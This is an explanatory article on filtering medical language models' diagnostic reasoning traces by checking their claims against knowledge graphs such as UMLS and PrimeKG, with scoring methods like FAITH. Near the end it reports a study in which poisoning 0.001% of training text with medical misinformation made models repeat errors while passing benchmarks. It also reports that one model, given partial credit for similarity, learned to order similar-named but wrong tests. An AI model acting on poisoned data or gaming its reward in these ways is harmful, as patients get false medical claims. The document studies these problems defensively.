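# Checking medical language models' diagnostic reasoning against knowledge graphs

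## Medical reasoning traces, knowledge graphs and what the filter does

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work through a medical case in writing before it names a disease. These written steps are called a reasoning trace. A trace can read like a careful doctor's notes and still contain a claim that no textbook supports. Developers produce tens of thousands of traces when they train a model, far more than doctors have time to read. Researchers have therefore tried to check the steps automatically against a medical knowledge graph, which stores facts about diseases, symptoms, tests and drugs as labelled links between them. Steps that the graph doesn't support count against the trace. This check acts as a filter that may keep the whole trace, only its opening, or none of it.

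### One patient, several turns

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman has had a dry cough for eight months, gets breathless on stairs and has had three chest infections in a year. She has bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways in the lungs that makes mucus harder to clear and infections more likely.

An exam question about this patient would give all the facts at once, including the CT scan, and ask for the disease. Most medical benchmarks for language models have this form, which *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls static. A doctor seeing her starts with the complaint and a physical examination, and has to ask for everything else.

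That process runs in turns. In each turn the model ranks the diagnoses it considers possible (this ranked list is the differential), names the uncertainty that matters most, orders tests and receives the results. The next turn starts from the enlarged body of evidence, and the exchange ends when the model commits to a diagnosis or runs out of turns. A sequence of turns is a diagnostic path. For the woman with the cough, a good one might go like this:

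- Turn 1: The differential is asthma, chronic bronchitis, bronchiectasis. The model orders a breathing test and a chest X-ray. The breathing test shows narrow airways that an inhaler does not open, and the X-ray shows thick airway walls.
- Turn 2: Bronchiectasis moves to the top and asthma drops off the list. The model orders a high-resolution CT scan of the chest, which shows widened airways.
- Turn 3: The model commits to bronchiectasis.

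Each turn gives the model chances to make mistakes that don't arise in exam questions. Hsu and colleagues examined 222 cases that MedGemma, Google's open medical model, had worked through, and found errors in 155. The model ordered some tests that had no clear connection to the diseases on its own list. It also kept a first diagnosis despite contrary evidence, or switched between unrelated ones. In longer exchanges, it lost track of which tests it had ordered and what the results were.

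### Nodes, links and hops

A knowledge graph stores items as nodes and joins them with labeled links. For example, a "symptom of" link may join the nodes for dry cough and bronchiectasis. The link and its two nodes form a triple, "dry cough, symptom of, bronchiectasis", which is the smallest claim a graph can confirm. A series of connected links forms a path, and each link on the path is one hop. The distance between two nodes is the number of hops on the shortest path between them.

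In an example from *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, 2025), a search starting from a patient's fever, cough and sepsis reaches two useful results, "Pneumonia and influenza" and "Respiratory distress syndrome", on the second hop. But a two-hop connection can also mean very little. If asthma and bronchiectasis are both linked to dry cough, they are at most two hops apart, however much they differ in cause and treatment.

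### The main graphs

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains, began as a way to make medical vocabularies compatible. It gives each concept one identifier and groups under it the names that different vocabularies use, which helps a program recognise that "shortness of breath" and "dyspnoea" are the same thing. According to NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026), it now holds about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies. The UMLS also records relations between concepts, about 15 million of them by Gao's figure, so it can serve as a graph. Many of those relations are useless for diagnosis, so a physician on Gao's team kept only 107 of the 270 types, including "causative agent of".

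Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, merged 20 sources into PrimeKG, a disease-centred graph of 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 links. It covers 17,080 diseases, 15,311 phenotypes (observable features, such as symptoms and signs) and 7,957 drugs. Proteins, pathways, biological processes and other molecular biology entries make up 57% of the nodes, since the graph's main purpose is research into how drugs act on disease. Two diseases can therefore be close together in the graph because they share a protein that no doctor would think of at the bedside.

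In PrimeKG, the labels on links matter as much as the distances between nodes. A link between a drug and a disease can be labelled as an indication, an off-label use or a contraindication. A drug that treats a disease and a drug that is dangerous for patients who have it can therefore both be one hop from that disease, and a program that only counts hops cannot distinguish them.

PrimeKG's source data date from 2021. In April 2026 the same Harvard laboratory published a newer graph, OptimusKG, whose developers say that many older graphs were released as single snapshots and soon became outdated. Vittor, Noori and colleagues report in *OptimusKG* that the graph has 190,531 nodes and 21,813,816 links from 65 datasets, more than five times as many links as PrimeKG. They had an AI agent search the scientific literature for evidence on a sample of 4,708 links, and it found some for 70.0%. For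 comparison, the agent also searched for evidence on 1,000 pairs of nodes that are not linked in the graph, and it found none for 83.4%.

Neither number can be read directly as an error rate. The developers attribute much of the missing 30% to experimental data that no article has yet discussed. The agent also found at least some evidence for one unlinked pair in six, so either the graph lacks true links or the agent accepts weak evidence. Support also varies widely by type of link. *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph* (2026), another version of the same paper, gives support rates of 89.6% for links at phenotype nodes, 65.0% at disease nodes and 29.6% at gene nodes. A check on symptoms therefore uses better-supported links than one that runs through genes.

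The same analysis found that most nodes in OptimusKG are only a few hops apart and that a few are heavily connected hubs. Hubs create shortcuts, so a short path through one is weak evidence that the two nodes at its ends are related. None of the literature test's starting nodes came from the best-connected tenth of each node type, so the test is less informative about links at hubs than about other links.

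Neither PrimeKG nor OptimusKG has nodes for medical tests. For the woman with the cough, a program could use them to look up whether bronchiectasis causes a cough, but not whether ordering a CT scan was sensible. ClinGraph does include tests. Johnson, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *ClinVec*, built it from eight vocabularies that hospitals use in electronic health records, with codes for diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests and procedures. It has 153,166 nodes and 2,873,025 links. None of the six other graphs they compared it with had nodes for laboratory tests or procedures. ClinGraph does not merge codes from different vocabularies, so one disease can appear as several nodes. Some of its links come from the UMLS, and others from automatic mining of the medical literature.

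All four graphs depend on decisions about what counts as one disease, and their sources differ widely on this. Chandak and colleagues give the example of autism, for which clinicians have identified three subtypes. Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, has six entries, the disease vocabulary MONDO has 37 subtypes, and the UMLS has 192. When one source has a single node and another has a hierarchy of subtypes, the same two diagnoses can be one hop apart in one graph and four in another, so a distance limit that works for one graph may not suit another.

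### Why the final diagnosis is not enough

The simplest way to sort diagnostic paths is outcome-only filtering, which keeps a path if its final diagnosis is correct and discards it otherwise. This keeps some bad paths and discards some good ones, as two more paths for the same patient show.

In one reasoning trace, the model starts with heart failure, orders a thyroid test, gets a normal result and diagnoses bronchiectasis in the next turn. The diagnosis is correct, but none of the earlier steps led to it. The filter keeps the trace, and a model trained on it learns to jump to diagnoses that its reasoning doesn't support.

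In the other attempt, the first two turns match the good path, except that the CT scan is unavailable. The model then focuses on the breathlessness and wrongly diagnoses heart failure. The filter discards the whole attempt, including the two sensible turns. Such losses add up on hard cases, where most attempts fail and a few sound early turns may be all there is to learn from.

Checking a model's final diagnosis also requires knowing the correct one. For a new patient, nobody knows it yet, so only the reasoning steps can be checked.

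A graph can test only some of what those steps contain. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a review of 44 studies, uses a classification that separates output that conflicts with established medical knowledge from output that conflicts with the information the model received. A general medical graph can help detect the first kind. If a trace reports widened airways on a CT scan that nobody performed, every medical claim in it may be true, and the graph has no record of this woman to check the result against.

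### Checking a trace and feeding the model facts

Much of the work that combines language models with medical graphs uses the graphs for purposes other than checking. Gao's DR.KNOWS, for example, uses the UMLS for retrieval. It searches for paths that fit a patient's notes, ranks them and gives the best ones to a language model before the model predicts the diagnoses. This changes the model's input, but the model may still fail to use the facts or use them incorrectly. Checking takes place after the model has written its text and changes what happens to that text.

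Developers can combine retrieval with checking, but using the same graph for both is risky. A false link in the graph can enter the trace during retrieval and then pass the check, because the check relies on the same link.

### Three places for a check, three verdicts

A check can run on a finished answer or on training examples, or it can serve as a reward during training. On a finished answer, it can flag a weak step for a doctor, hold the answer back, or make the model try again.

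Developers can use the check to choose which training examples a model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust an existing model's internal numbers to make it more likely to produce text like a set of worked examples. The model learns whatever the examples contain, including any bad steps.

The third use is in reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own attempts at a task and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. Training then makes behaviour that earned high rewards more common. A graph can supply part of the reward. For example, a test might earn credit only if the leading diagnosis is no further from the correct one after the result than before it.

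The check can use more information in training than in the clinic. Training cases often come from published reports with a known final diagnosis, so a program can measure how far each turn's leading diagnosis is from the correct one. With a new patient, it can assess only whether the steps are coherent, meaning that each symptom belongs to the disease it is linked to and each change in the differential is connected to earlier tests.

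Hsu and colleagues' MedAction project turns published case reports into training data. Its filter keeps a whole diagnostic path, keeps only the opening turns, or rejects the path. It keeps all of the three-turn path to bronchiectasis, but only the first two turns of the path that went wrong after the missing CT scan. It would reject a path that moved from asthma to panic disorder and then to an overactive thyroid, and never again came as close to bronchiectasis as its first guess.

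The lucky path is harder to classify because it ends on the right disease. A check on the distance to the correct diagnosis would keep the whole path. Catching it requires checking whether a thyroid test gave the model any reason to change its diagnosis.

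## Turning a diagnostic step into claims a graph can check

A knowledge graph holds triples, so a program has to translate a prose reasoning trace into the same form before checking it. The program splits the trace into steps, extracts claims from each step, matches their terms to nodes, and decides how to handle terms that have no match. A mistake at any of these points can produce a wrong verdict, even if the graph is complete and correct.

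Here is a sentence that a model might write in its first turn about the woman with the cough:

"Her dry cough for eight months and repeated chest infections, with no fever, suggest bronchiectasis."

### From sentences to triples

MedAction avoids much of the work by making the model write in fixed sections. Hsu and colleagues prompt the model for numbered reasoning steps, a ranked list of diagnoses with one sentence of reasoning for each, the most important open question, the tests to order and a conclusion. A program can read the diagnoses directly from the list. A second prompt collects the names of all ordered tests, wherever they appear, and splits entries such as "CBC, CMP, LFTs" (three sets of blood tests) into separate items.

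MedAction's graph measures use only these names, not the sentence about the cough, because they are based on distances between diagnoses and tests. If the model had written that a rash suggests bronchiectasis, the list of diagnoses and the distances would be the same.

Checking the sentence itself requires triples. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, present a checker called FAITH, which they built for answers to medical questions. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract claims in two passes. The first pass lists the medical entities, which here are dry cough, repeated chest infections, fever and bronchiectasis. The second pass works out how they are related:

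- dry cough, symptom of, bronchiectasis
- repeated chest infections, symptom of, bronchiectasis

Fever is also on the list of entities, so a careless second pass might add "fever, symptom of, bronchiectasis", even though fever appears in the model's output only as a symptom the woman doesn't have.

FAITH's prompts include five worked examples written by clinicians. FAITH also prompts GPT-4o several times to find missed claims, then has it review the extracted claims critically and remove any it made up.

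### How well extraction works

Zhou and colleagues tested this stage separately on two expert-annotated text collections, BioRED (abstracts of biomedical articles) and DDI13 (drug interactions). They compared FAITH with QuickUMLS, an older program that finds medical concepts without a language model. All the versions that used a language model did better on both collections. Repeated questioning mainly raised recall, the share of true claims that the extractor finds. The suspicious rereading mainly prevented a drop in precision, the share of extracted claims that are right. Using both worked best. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini made little difference, and the open models Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were slightly worse.

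QuickUMLS is a weak baseline, though, because it finds concepts but not the relations between them. Abstracts are also easier to process than a trace, in which the model compares several diseases and revises its conclusions.

A test of relations alone gave much weaker results. In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Assi, Karabadji and colleagues gave several models 75 BioRED abstracts with the entities already marked, so the models only had to identify which entities were related and how. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 30.7%, while models trained specifically on BioRED score above 60%. Some errors came from using a different label from the dataset's, such as "results in" instead of "positive correlation". A graph checker has the same problem, because it must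 match the model's wording to the graph's own set of relations.

The researchers then added a second prompt, the critic, which compares each extracted claim with the original text and rejects it if the text negates it, only speculates about it or states it the other way round. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the critic raised precision from 33.1% to 74.1% but also removed more than half of the correct claims. It cut false claims by 92.6%, from 95 to 7, and the precision figures imply that correct claims fell from about 47 to about 20. The model had found only 7.4% of the relations even before the critic was applied. With Gemini 3 Pro, the critic barely changed precision, which went from 38.3% to 39.9%.

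If the extractor has low recall, the filter leaves much of the trace unchecked. A trace with one sound claim and four bad ones looks fine if the extractor finds only the sound one.

### Two ways to link a term

The next task is entity linking. FAITH looks up each claim's terms and the graph's node names in the UMLS, and matches terms to nodes that share a concept identifier. If either term in a claim has no match, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

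MedAction uses MedCPT, a retrieval model trained on search logs from PubMed, the database of medical literature. It turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program can then pick the node whose name is closest to the term. This handles unusual wording better than a dictionary does. But there is always a closest node, even for a disease that isn't in the graph, and Hsu and colleagues don't describe a similarity cut-off below which their filter treats a term as unmatched.

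If neither the UMLS lookup nor the graph has an entry for "repeated chest infections", FAITH drops the second claim and scores the sentence on the dry cough alone. A similarity search might return "chest infection", which loses only the word "repeated", or it might return an infection of the chest wall, which is a different illness. In that case, the program would calculate a distance from the wrong node, and the result would not show the error.

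Zhou and colleagues call leaving out unmatched claims conservative, and it does keep guesses out of the score. But a claim about an invented disease also has no match, so FAITH treats it the same way as a claim about a real disease missing from the UMLS. If nine of an answer's ten claims are unverifiable, its score depends only on the tenth. Anyone using the score therefore needs to see the share of claims left out alongside it.

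MedAction also uses node identifiers to decide whether the differential has changed between two turns, so wrong matches cause errors there too. Comparing identifiers is sensible when the model only rewords a diagnosis. But the program misses a real change if it matches two different diseases to the same node, and it records a false one if it matches two names for one disease to different nodes.

In later reinforcement learning experiments, Hsu and colleagues used a stricter method for a related task, matching the tests a model orders to those documented in the case report. The program first looks for an exact match after standardizing spelling and abbreviations, then tries a list of synonyms. If both fail, it uses MedCPT, but only to propose candidates and discard poor ones. Another language model decides whether the requested test and a candidate are the same. If not, the request counts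 as unavailable.

The same experiments showed why similarity is not enough. When the researchers gave partial credit for tests or diagnoses that resembled the right ones, the model learned to order tests that had similar names but served different diagnostic purposes. It also settled quickly on wrong diseases in the right organ.

Some programs instead replace an unmatched term with a fixed concept. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, reviewed 25 studies that use the UMLS to help models answer medical questions, and read the code where it was public. They found that several systems inserted the amino acid serine when they found no match for the question, and ethanol when they found none for the answer. None of the papers mentioned this. It did little harm in question answering, where accuracy was about the same with a random concept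 or with no graph facts. It would do more harm in a filter, because the program would judge a step by its distance from ethanol.

### How often linking goes wrong

Zeng and colleagues also checked links by hand, judging all 219 concepts that two widely used linkers, MetaMap and scispaCy, returned for 40 answer options from ten exam questions. Only 35.6% of MetaMap's links and 46.7% of scispaCy's were correct. The rest were wrong or too general to be clinically useful. Yet MetaMap found at least one correct concept for every option, and scispaCy did for 36 of the 40. The right node is usually among the results, so the difficulty is choosing it. The sample is small, but its short phrases are much like the entries in a differential.

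Short phrases are also more likely to get no match, since they give a linker little context. QA-GNN, one of the question-answering systems in the review, linked nothing in 58.8% of answer options, compared with 3.3% of the much longer questions. It used only two of the UMLS's source vocabularies. A similar system with a broader selection linked nothing in 24.5% of options, and MetaMap linked nothing in about 1%.

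Even with the same linker, moving from the first UMLS release of 2020 to the first of 2021 raised the average number of linked concepts per question from 57.7 to 71.8. A routine update could therefore change whether a filter accepts a given trace, and 84% of the studies in the review don't report which release they used.

Another option is to have a strong language model do the linking. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. The models had to match terms in hospital discharge summaries to codes in SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary included in the UMLS. Even when the researchers marked the words to link, between 13.6% and 19.3% of the codes the models returned did not exist in the current US edition. The models chose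 the correct code for only 29.8% to 45.3% of the terms. They had the most trouble with short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV and RDW.

The accuracy figures need some caution because the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing linker, and they say their relabelling of the data favours that linker. The rate of invented codes doesn't depend on those labels because it only measures whether the codes exist.

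Invented codes are also the easier problem to solve. A few lines of software can catch most of them by checking the last digit. When the model had to choose from the five most similar SNOMED CT names retrieved by the program, invented codes almost vanished, but recall was only 23% to 25%. On the benchmark's main score, which measures how well the labelled stretches of text overlap for each concept, no language model got above 15% in any set-up. An open-source dictionary-based linker reached 50.5%, though it had the advantage of training on part of the same labelled data.

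*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) found a pattern in errors of this kind when it tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on two vocabularies, one for observable features of disease and one for parts of cells. The best predictor of success was the model's likely exposure to the identifier, and the models almost always failed on very rarely used terms. This is a reason for a diagnostic filter to look identifiers up, as FAITH does, rather than ask a model to recall them. Recall would fail most often for rare diseases, where a doctor would most want a second check.

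### What a triple leaves out

Even with perfect extraction and linking, a triple contains less information than the sentence it came from. The examples in this table are invented and all concern the woman with the cough.

| In the trace | Bare triple | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "She has no fever, so pneumonia is less likely" | fever, symptom of, pneumonia | The symptom is absent |
| "A dry cough for eight months" | dry cough, symptom of, bronchiectasis | Eight months is too long for an ordinary chest cold |
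| "Severe breathlessness suggests heart failure" | breathlessness, symptom of, heart failure | She is only breathless on stairs |
| "This might be bronchiectasis" | patient, has, bronchiectasis | The model is not sure |

A general graph would support the triples about fever, cough and breathlessness even if this woman had none of those symptoms. It would also support a finding from a CT scan that nobody performed. If the reasoning in the trace were that she had a high fever and therefore probably had pneumonia, the program would extract the same first triple and accept it.

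Assi and colleagues' critic addresses part of this. In one of their examples, a model extracted "metformin, treats, patients" from a text saying that metformin "is not recommended" for certain patients. The critic detected the negation and rejected the claim. In another, the model recorded a definite association between two drugs that the text said "may potentially interact", and the critic rejected the claim as speculation. The critic also sometimes rejected a correct claim because a long aside separated the drug from the verb.

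Rejecting speculation suits a database of established facts better than it suits diagnosis, since a differential is a list of possibilities. A better design for a diagnostic trace would keep the uncertain claim and record its uncertainty, along with whether the finding is present, when it began, how severe it is and whether the claim concerns this patient or the disease in general. A graph could then check the medical part of the claim, but the other details would have to be checked against a different source.

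### Checking facts about the patient

A claim that the woman has a fever should be checked against her medical record. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) does this kind of check on discharge summaries, the documents a hospital writes when a patient leaves. It builds a separate small graph for each patient from the hospital's records, with nodes for diagnoses, drugs, symptoms, test results, vital signs and procedures. For each sentence of the summary, the program retrieves the most relevant nodes and their neighbours, and a language model compares the sentence with them.

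CuraView then gives the sentence one of four grades. E1 means the record explicitly supports it, and E2 means the support is indirect, as when long-term use of metformin suggests diabetes. E3 means the record has nothing to support it, and E4 means the record contradicts it. FAITH sets aside a claim it can't match, while CuraView can flag one as suspicious. Both choices are reasonable, because FAITH uses a general graph, which can't contain all of medicine, while CuraView uses a patient's record, and a hospital ought to have a record of an operation it performed.

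Building the patient graph raises the linking problem again on a smaller scale. In one case, the standard extraction prompts produced a graph with 240 nodes in seven disconnected pieces, including three nodes for the same patient. Prompts written for medical records merged duplicates such as "T2DM" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" and cut the total to 58 nodes in one connected graph. Detection F1 rose from 0.553 to 0.791 with the new prompts.

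To test the system, Ye and colleagues had a language model insert errors into real discharge summaries and counted how many CuraView found. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, CuraView's best version reached an F1 of 0.831 for contradictions of the record, with a recall of 90.9% and a precision of 76.5%. F1 was far lower for individual types of error: 0.625 for time, 0.594 for medication, 0.278 for diagnosis and 0.154 for negation. Part of the gap probably comes from sentences that CuraView rightly flagged but assigned to the wrong type, but a patient graph still does not solve the "no fever" problem by itself.

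In individual cases, CuraView detected when a patient's clean cardiac history became a history of heart attack, but missed the change from "chest pain" to "severe chest pain" because the record had no measure of severity to compare it with. It also raised a false alarm about fluids a patient had received through a drip, because the hospital had not entered them as a separate procedure.

The inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own, either. When Ye and colleagues ran CuraView on 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, an open medical model, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences and labeled 38 of those as invented facts. No doctor confirmed the flags. In the main test, CuraView's F1 was lower for invented facts than for any other error type, at 0.111.

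Timing is easier to check when the record has dates. *DOSSIER*, another system for checking claims against health records, turns a claim into a database query over a patient's timestamped vital signs, drugs and laboratory results. A query can check, for example, whether any temperature reading in a given week was above 38 °C. DOSSIER does this without showing the private record to a language model.

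Neither system was built for diagnostic paths, but those paths already contain the material for such a check. MedAction keeps a running list of the tests a model has ordered and the results it has received. This list and the opening description of the patient together form a small record. For the sentence about the woman with the cough, a program could use that record to check whether she has had a dry cough for eight months and repeated infections, and whether anyone found a fever. The general graph would then be needed only to check whether a dry cough and repeated chest infections are signs of bronchiectasis.

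## Scoring claims and screening finished answers

Once a program has turned "her dry cough suggests bronchiectasis" into a triple and linked both terms to nodes, it checks how well the graph supports the claim. Some programs return yes or no, while others return a score that developers can use to rank claims and choose a cut-off. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on finished answers.

### From a look-up to a path

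The simplest rule accepts a claim only if the graph contains that exact triple. This rule can reject a correct claim, because a graph may store a true fact indirectly. For example, it might link dry cough to chronic cough, and chronic cough to bronchiectasis, without linking dry cough to bronchiectasis.

Counting hops solves that problem. The program finds the shortest path between the two nodes and treats a short path as better support than a long one. However, a hop count ignores labels such as PrimeKG's "indication" and "contraindication". Propranolol, a heart drug, can trigger a dangerous asthma attack, so a graph could join it to asthma with a "contraindication" link. A model's claim that propranolol treats asthma would then get the best possible score, because the two nodes are one hop apart. A stricter limit on path length wouldn't catch the error, since no path between two nodes is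 shorter than one hop.

A better rule also compares the labels on the path with the relation in the claim. "Treats" is close in meaning to "indication" and should be far from "contraindication". The rule can also score paths lower if they run through very general nodes, or hubs, which create misleading shortcuts. For example, a path might join rash to bronchiectasis through "infection".

### FAITH's formula

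FAITH, the checker that Zhou and colleagues built, combines path length, link labels and general nodes in one score. It uses only the shortest path, because searching every path in a large medical graph would take too long. It first measures how well the labels on that path match the claim:

$$S(p,t)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\cos(r_i,\hat r)$$

It then works out a cost for the path and divides the match by that cost:

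$$C(p,t)=\frac{1}{u(r_{k-1},\hat r)}+\sum_{i=1}^{k-2}\frac{\exp(\alpha\,PR(e_{i+1}))}{u(r_i,\hat r)}$$

$$W(p,t)=\frac{S(p,t)}{C(p,t)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $t$ is the claim, and $\hat r$ is the relation in it, such as "symptom of".
- $p$ is the shortest path. It has $k$ nodes, $e_1$ to $e_k$, and $k-1$ links with the labels $r_1$ to $r_{k-1}$.
- $\cos(r_i,\hat r)$ is the cosine similarity of two labels. An embedding model turns each label into numbers, as MedCPT does with terms, and the similarity is 1 if the two lists point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposite directions.
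- $S(p,t)$ is the average of those similarities along the path.
- $PR(e_{i+1})$ is the PageRank of a node between the two ends. PageRank measures how central a node is, and is high for nodes that many other well-connected nodes link to.
- $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how much centrality counts. Zhou and colleagues use 100.
- $u(r_i,\hat r)$ measures how often two types of link meet at the same node in the graph. Higher values mean that the two types are more closely related.
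- $C(p,t)$ is the cost of the path.
- $W(p,t)$ is the score for the claim, between −1 and 1.

Each link on the path adds a term to $C$, so $C$ is higher for longer paths. It is also higher if a link's type rarely occurs alongside the claim's relation, or if the path runs through a central node.

The table works through one true claim and one false one. All the values are invented.

| | True claim | False claim |
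|---|---|---|
| Claim | dry cough, symptom of, bronchiectasis | rash, symptom of, bronchiectasis |
| Shortest path | dry cough → bronchiectasis | rash → infection → bronchiectasis |
| Labels on the path | "manifestation of" | "sign of", "associated with" |
| Similarity to "symptom of" | 0.85 | 0.90, 0.30 |
| $S$ | 0.85 | (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60 |
| $u$ | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.30 |
| PageRank of the middle node | no middle node | 0.002 |
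| $C$ | 1 / 0.90 = 1.11 | $e^{0.2}$ / 0.90 + 1 / 0.30 = 4.69 |
| $W$ | 0.85 / 1.11 = 0.77 | 0.60 / 4.69 = 0.13 |

The false claim scores much lower, but still above zero. Zhou and colleagues interpret negative scores as contradictions, but a score can be negative only if the labels on the path point away from the claim's relation. A claim that is merely baseless usually gets a small positive score, so a filter needs a cut-off above zero.

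Most of the drop in the example comes from the vague label "associated with". The general node in the middle matters little, because without its penalty the score would be 0.135 instead of 0.128. Standard PageRank values add up to 1 across the whole graph. Zhou and colleagues used the UMLS, which has 3.4 million concepts, so an average node would have a PageRank of about 0.0000003. The invented value for "infection" is more than 6,000 times that. With $\alpha$ at 100, the penalty noticeably affects only a few very large hubs.

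The propranolol claim's score depends heavily on the embedding model. Suppose $u$ is 0.40 for "contraindication" and "treats". If the model gives the two labels a similarity of −0.50, the claim scores −0.20 and the filter can catch it. But embedding models often give words with opposite meanings similar numbers, because people use those words in similar sentences. With a similarity of 0.60, the claim would score 0.24, higher than the harmless mistake about the rash.

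FAITH scores a whole answer by averaging its claims' scores, which can hide a single dangerous claim. Nine claims at 0.77 and the propranolol claim at −0.20 average 0.67. Ten true claims with less direct paths might average 0.50, and a filter that used the average would withhold them before the answer containing the propranolol claim. The lowest score is probably a better guide for a diagnostic trace, where one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. FAITH keeps each claim's score, so developers could filter by the lowest one.

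### How the scores compare with doctors' judgments

Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 UK clinicians with at least five years of practice and had each grade five answers. The pool of answers covered 16 questions from MS-AKT, a multiple-choice medical dataset, and each answer was written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the people who set the questions. The clinicians graded factuality, relevance and potential harm from 1 to 5, and gave an overall grade. At least two clinicians graded each answer, and they agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

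FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' grades, the highest of any method compared. The correlation was only 0.081 for BLEU-4, an older measure that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Unlike BLEU-4, FAITH does not need a reference answer.

The study was small. Sixteen questions with three possible sources give at most 48 different answers, and with 48 the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.5 to 0.8. The clinicians also ranked the official answers highest, GPT-4o second and Llama 3.1 last. Some of the correlation may therefore come from FAITH distinguishing good sources from bad ones, which is easier than distinguishing good answers from bad ones by the same model.

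For filtering steps, it matters more whether FAITH can find the mistake within an answer. Clinicians picked out the most incorrect claim in each answer they gave less than full marks for factuality. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, for an F1 of 0.62. In 83.6% of these answers, the clinicians' chosen claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest.

That last figure depends on how many claims the answers contained. In an answer with ten claims, five picked at random would include the marked one half the time, and in an answer with six they would include it 83% of the time. The test also used only answers in which a doctor had already found fault, so it doesn't measure how often FAITH would flag an answer with no mistakes. Still, it is reasonable to use the score to pick five claims for a doctor to reread, even though it isn't accurate enough to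 be the only basis for deleting a claim.

Nearly half of the errors that FAITH identified in GPT-4o's answers involved the observable features of diseases. These errors were especially common when the model tried to work out a disease from a patient's signs, which matters for diagnosis because a diagnostic trace consists largely of claims about these features.

Two other tests gave good results but were easier. FAITH's scores separated five language models on all four of Zhou and colleagues' question sets, while several other measures gave some of the models nearly the same score. FAITH's scores also barely changed when GPT-4o paraphrased each answer ten times. But GPT-4o was told to keep the medical terms and relations, which a graph checker has to match. Rewording that changed the terms, such as a doctor writing "short of breath" instead of "dyspnoea", would be a harder test.

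Outside question answering, FAITH scores had a correlation of 0.61 with experts' factuality ratings of 345 summaries of clinical trials. Zhou and colleagues left out clinical decision-making because it also tests a model's reasoning, and they wanted to measure factual accuracy alone. The results therefore cover medical facts in short texts, not a differential diagnosis that changes over several turns.

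### Withholding weak answers

A score is useful in practice if withholding low-scoring answers leaves a better set. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. They withheld between 5% and 50% of the answers, starting with those that had the lowest FAITH scores. For comparison, they withheld the same shares based on the model's own uncertainty.

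Both methods raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, and FAITH raised it more. FAITH also improved the factuality of the explanations more, but the researchers measured factuality with FAITH itself, so removing the lowest-scoring answers was bound to raise it. Accuracy is the better evidence because it is measured against the exam's answer key.

FAITH also worked as a trigger for retrieval. When an answer scored below the cut-off, the program looked up relevant facts in the graph and gave them to the model. This again improved accuracy and factuality, and it requires fewer lookups than retrieving facts for every question. However, it carries the risk of using one graph for both retrieval and checking.

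A model's uncertainty can also be a good trigger. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, two newer models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could abstain when judging possible answers to multiple-choice medical questions. The program consulted a medical ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and their relationships, only when a model abstained. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. Abstaining was a real sign of doubt, since the models were less confident in those cases. However, this method can't catch a false claim that the model is sure of, whereas a graph score doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

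### Damaging the graph on purpose

Zhou and colleagues tested how much FAITH depends on the quality of its graph by damaging the UMLS in three ways. They deleted 20% of the links at random, deleted 20% of the nodes along with all their links, or added random false links equal to 20% of the total. Deleting nodes and adding false links made FAITH perform worse, but Zhou and colleagues don't list deleting links among the harmful changes.

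The graph's structure probably explains this. If one link disappears, another path only a hop or two longer often connects the same two nodes, so the score falls a little. If a node disappears, FAITH can't match the term and leaves the claim out of the score. A false link can create a short path between unrelated things, and because FAITH uses only the shortest path, that path replaces the longer, more accurate one.

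Real gaps are not random, however, since a graph is more likely to lack links for a rare disease than for asthma. Where a disease has only a few links, there may be no other path if one is missing. Zhou and colleagues also repeated their main experiments with the graphs PrimeKG and OGBL-biokg. FAITH still ranked the language models in the same order, but its performance depended on the graph.

### A look-up screen for harmful text

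Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, built a stricter screen for a different purpose, to catch errors from models trained on misinformation. They showed that replacing just 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so those tests wouldn't have exposed them. They also tried to repair a corrupted model with cautious prompts, retrieved research abstracts and further training on medical questions. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output, so they turned to checking what the model writes.

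Their screen works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts triples from the text.
2. MedCPT, the same embedding model that MedAction uses, matches each term and relation to the closest ones in the graph. If the graph contains an exact match, the program ignores the near ones.
3. The program looks up the resulting triple. If the graph doesn't contain it, the program treats the claim as false.
4. If the original claim was negative, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the program reverses the verdict.

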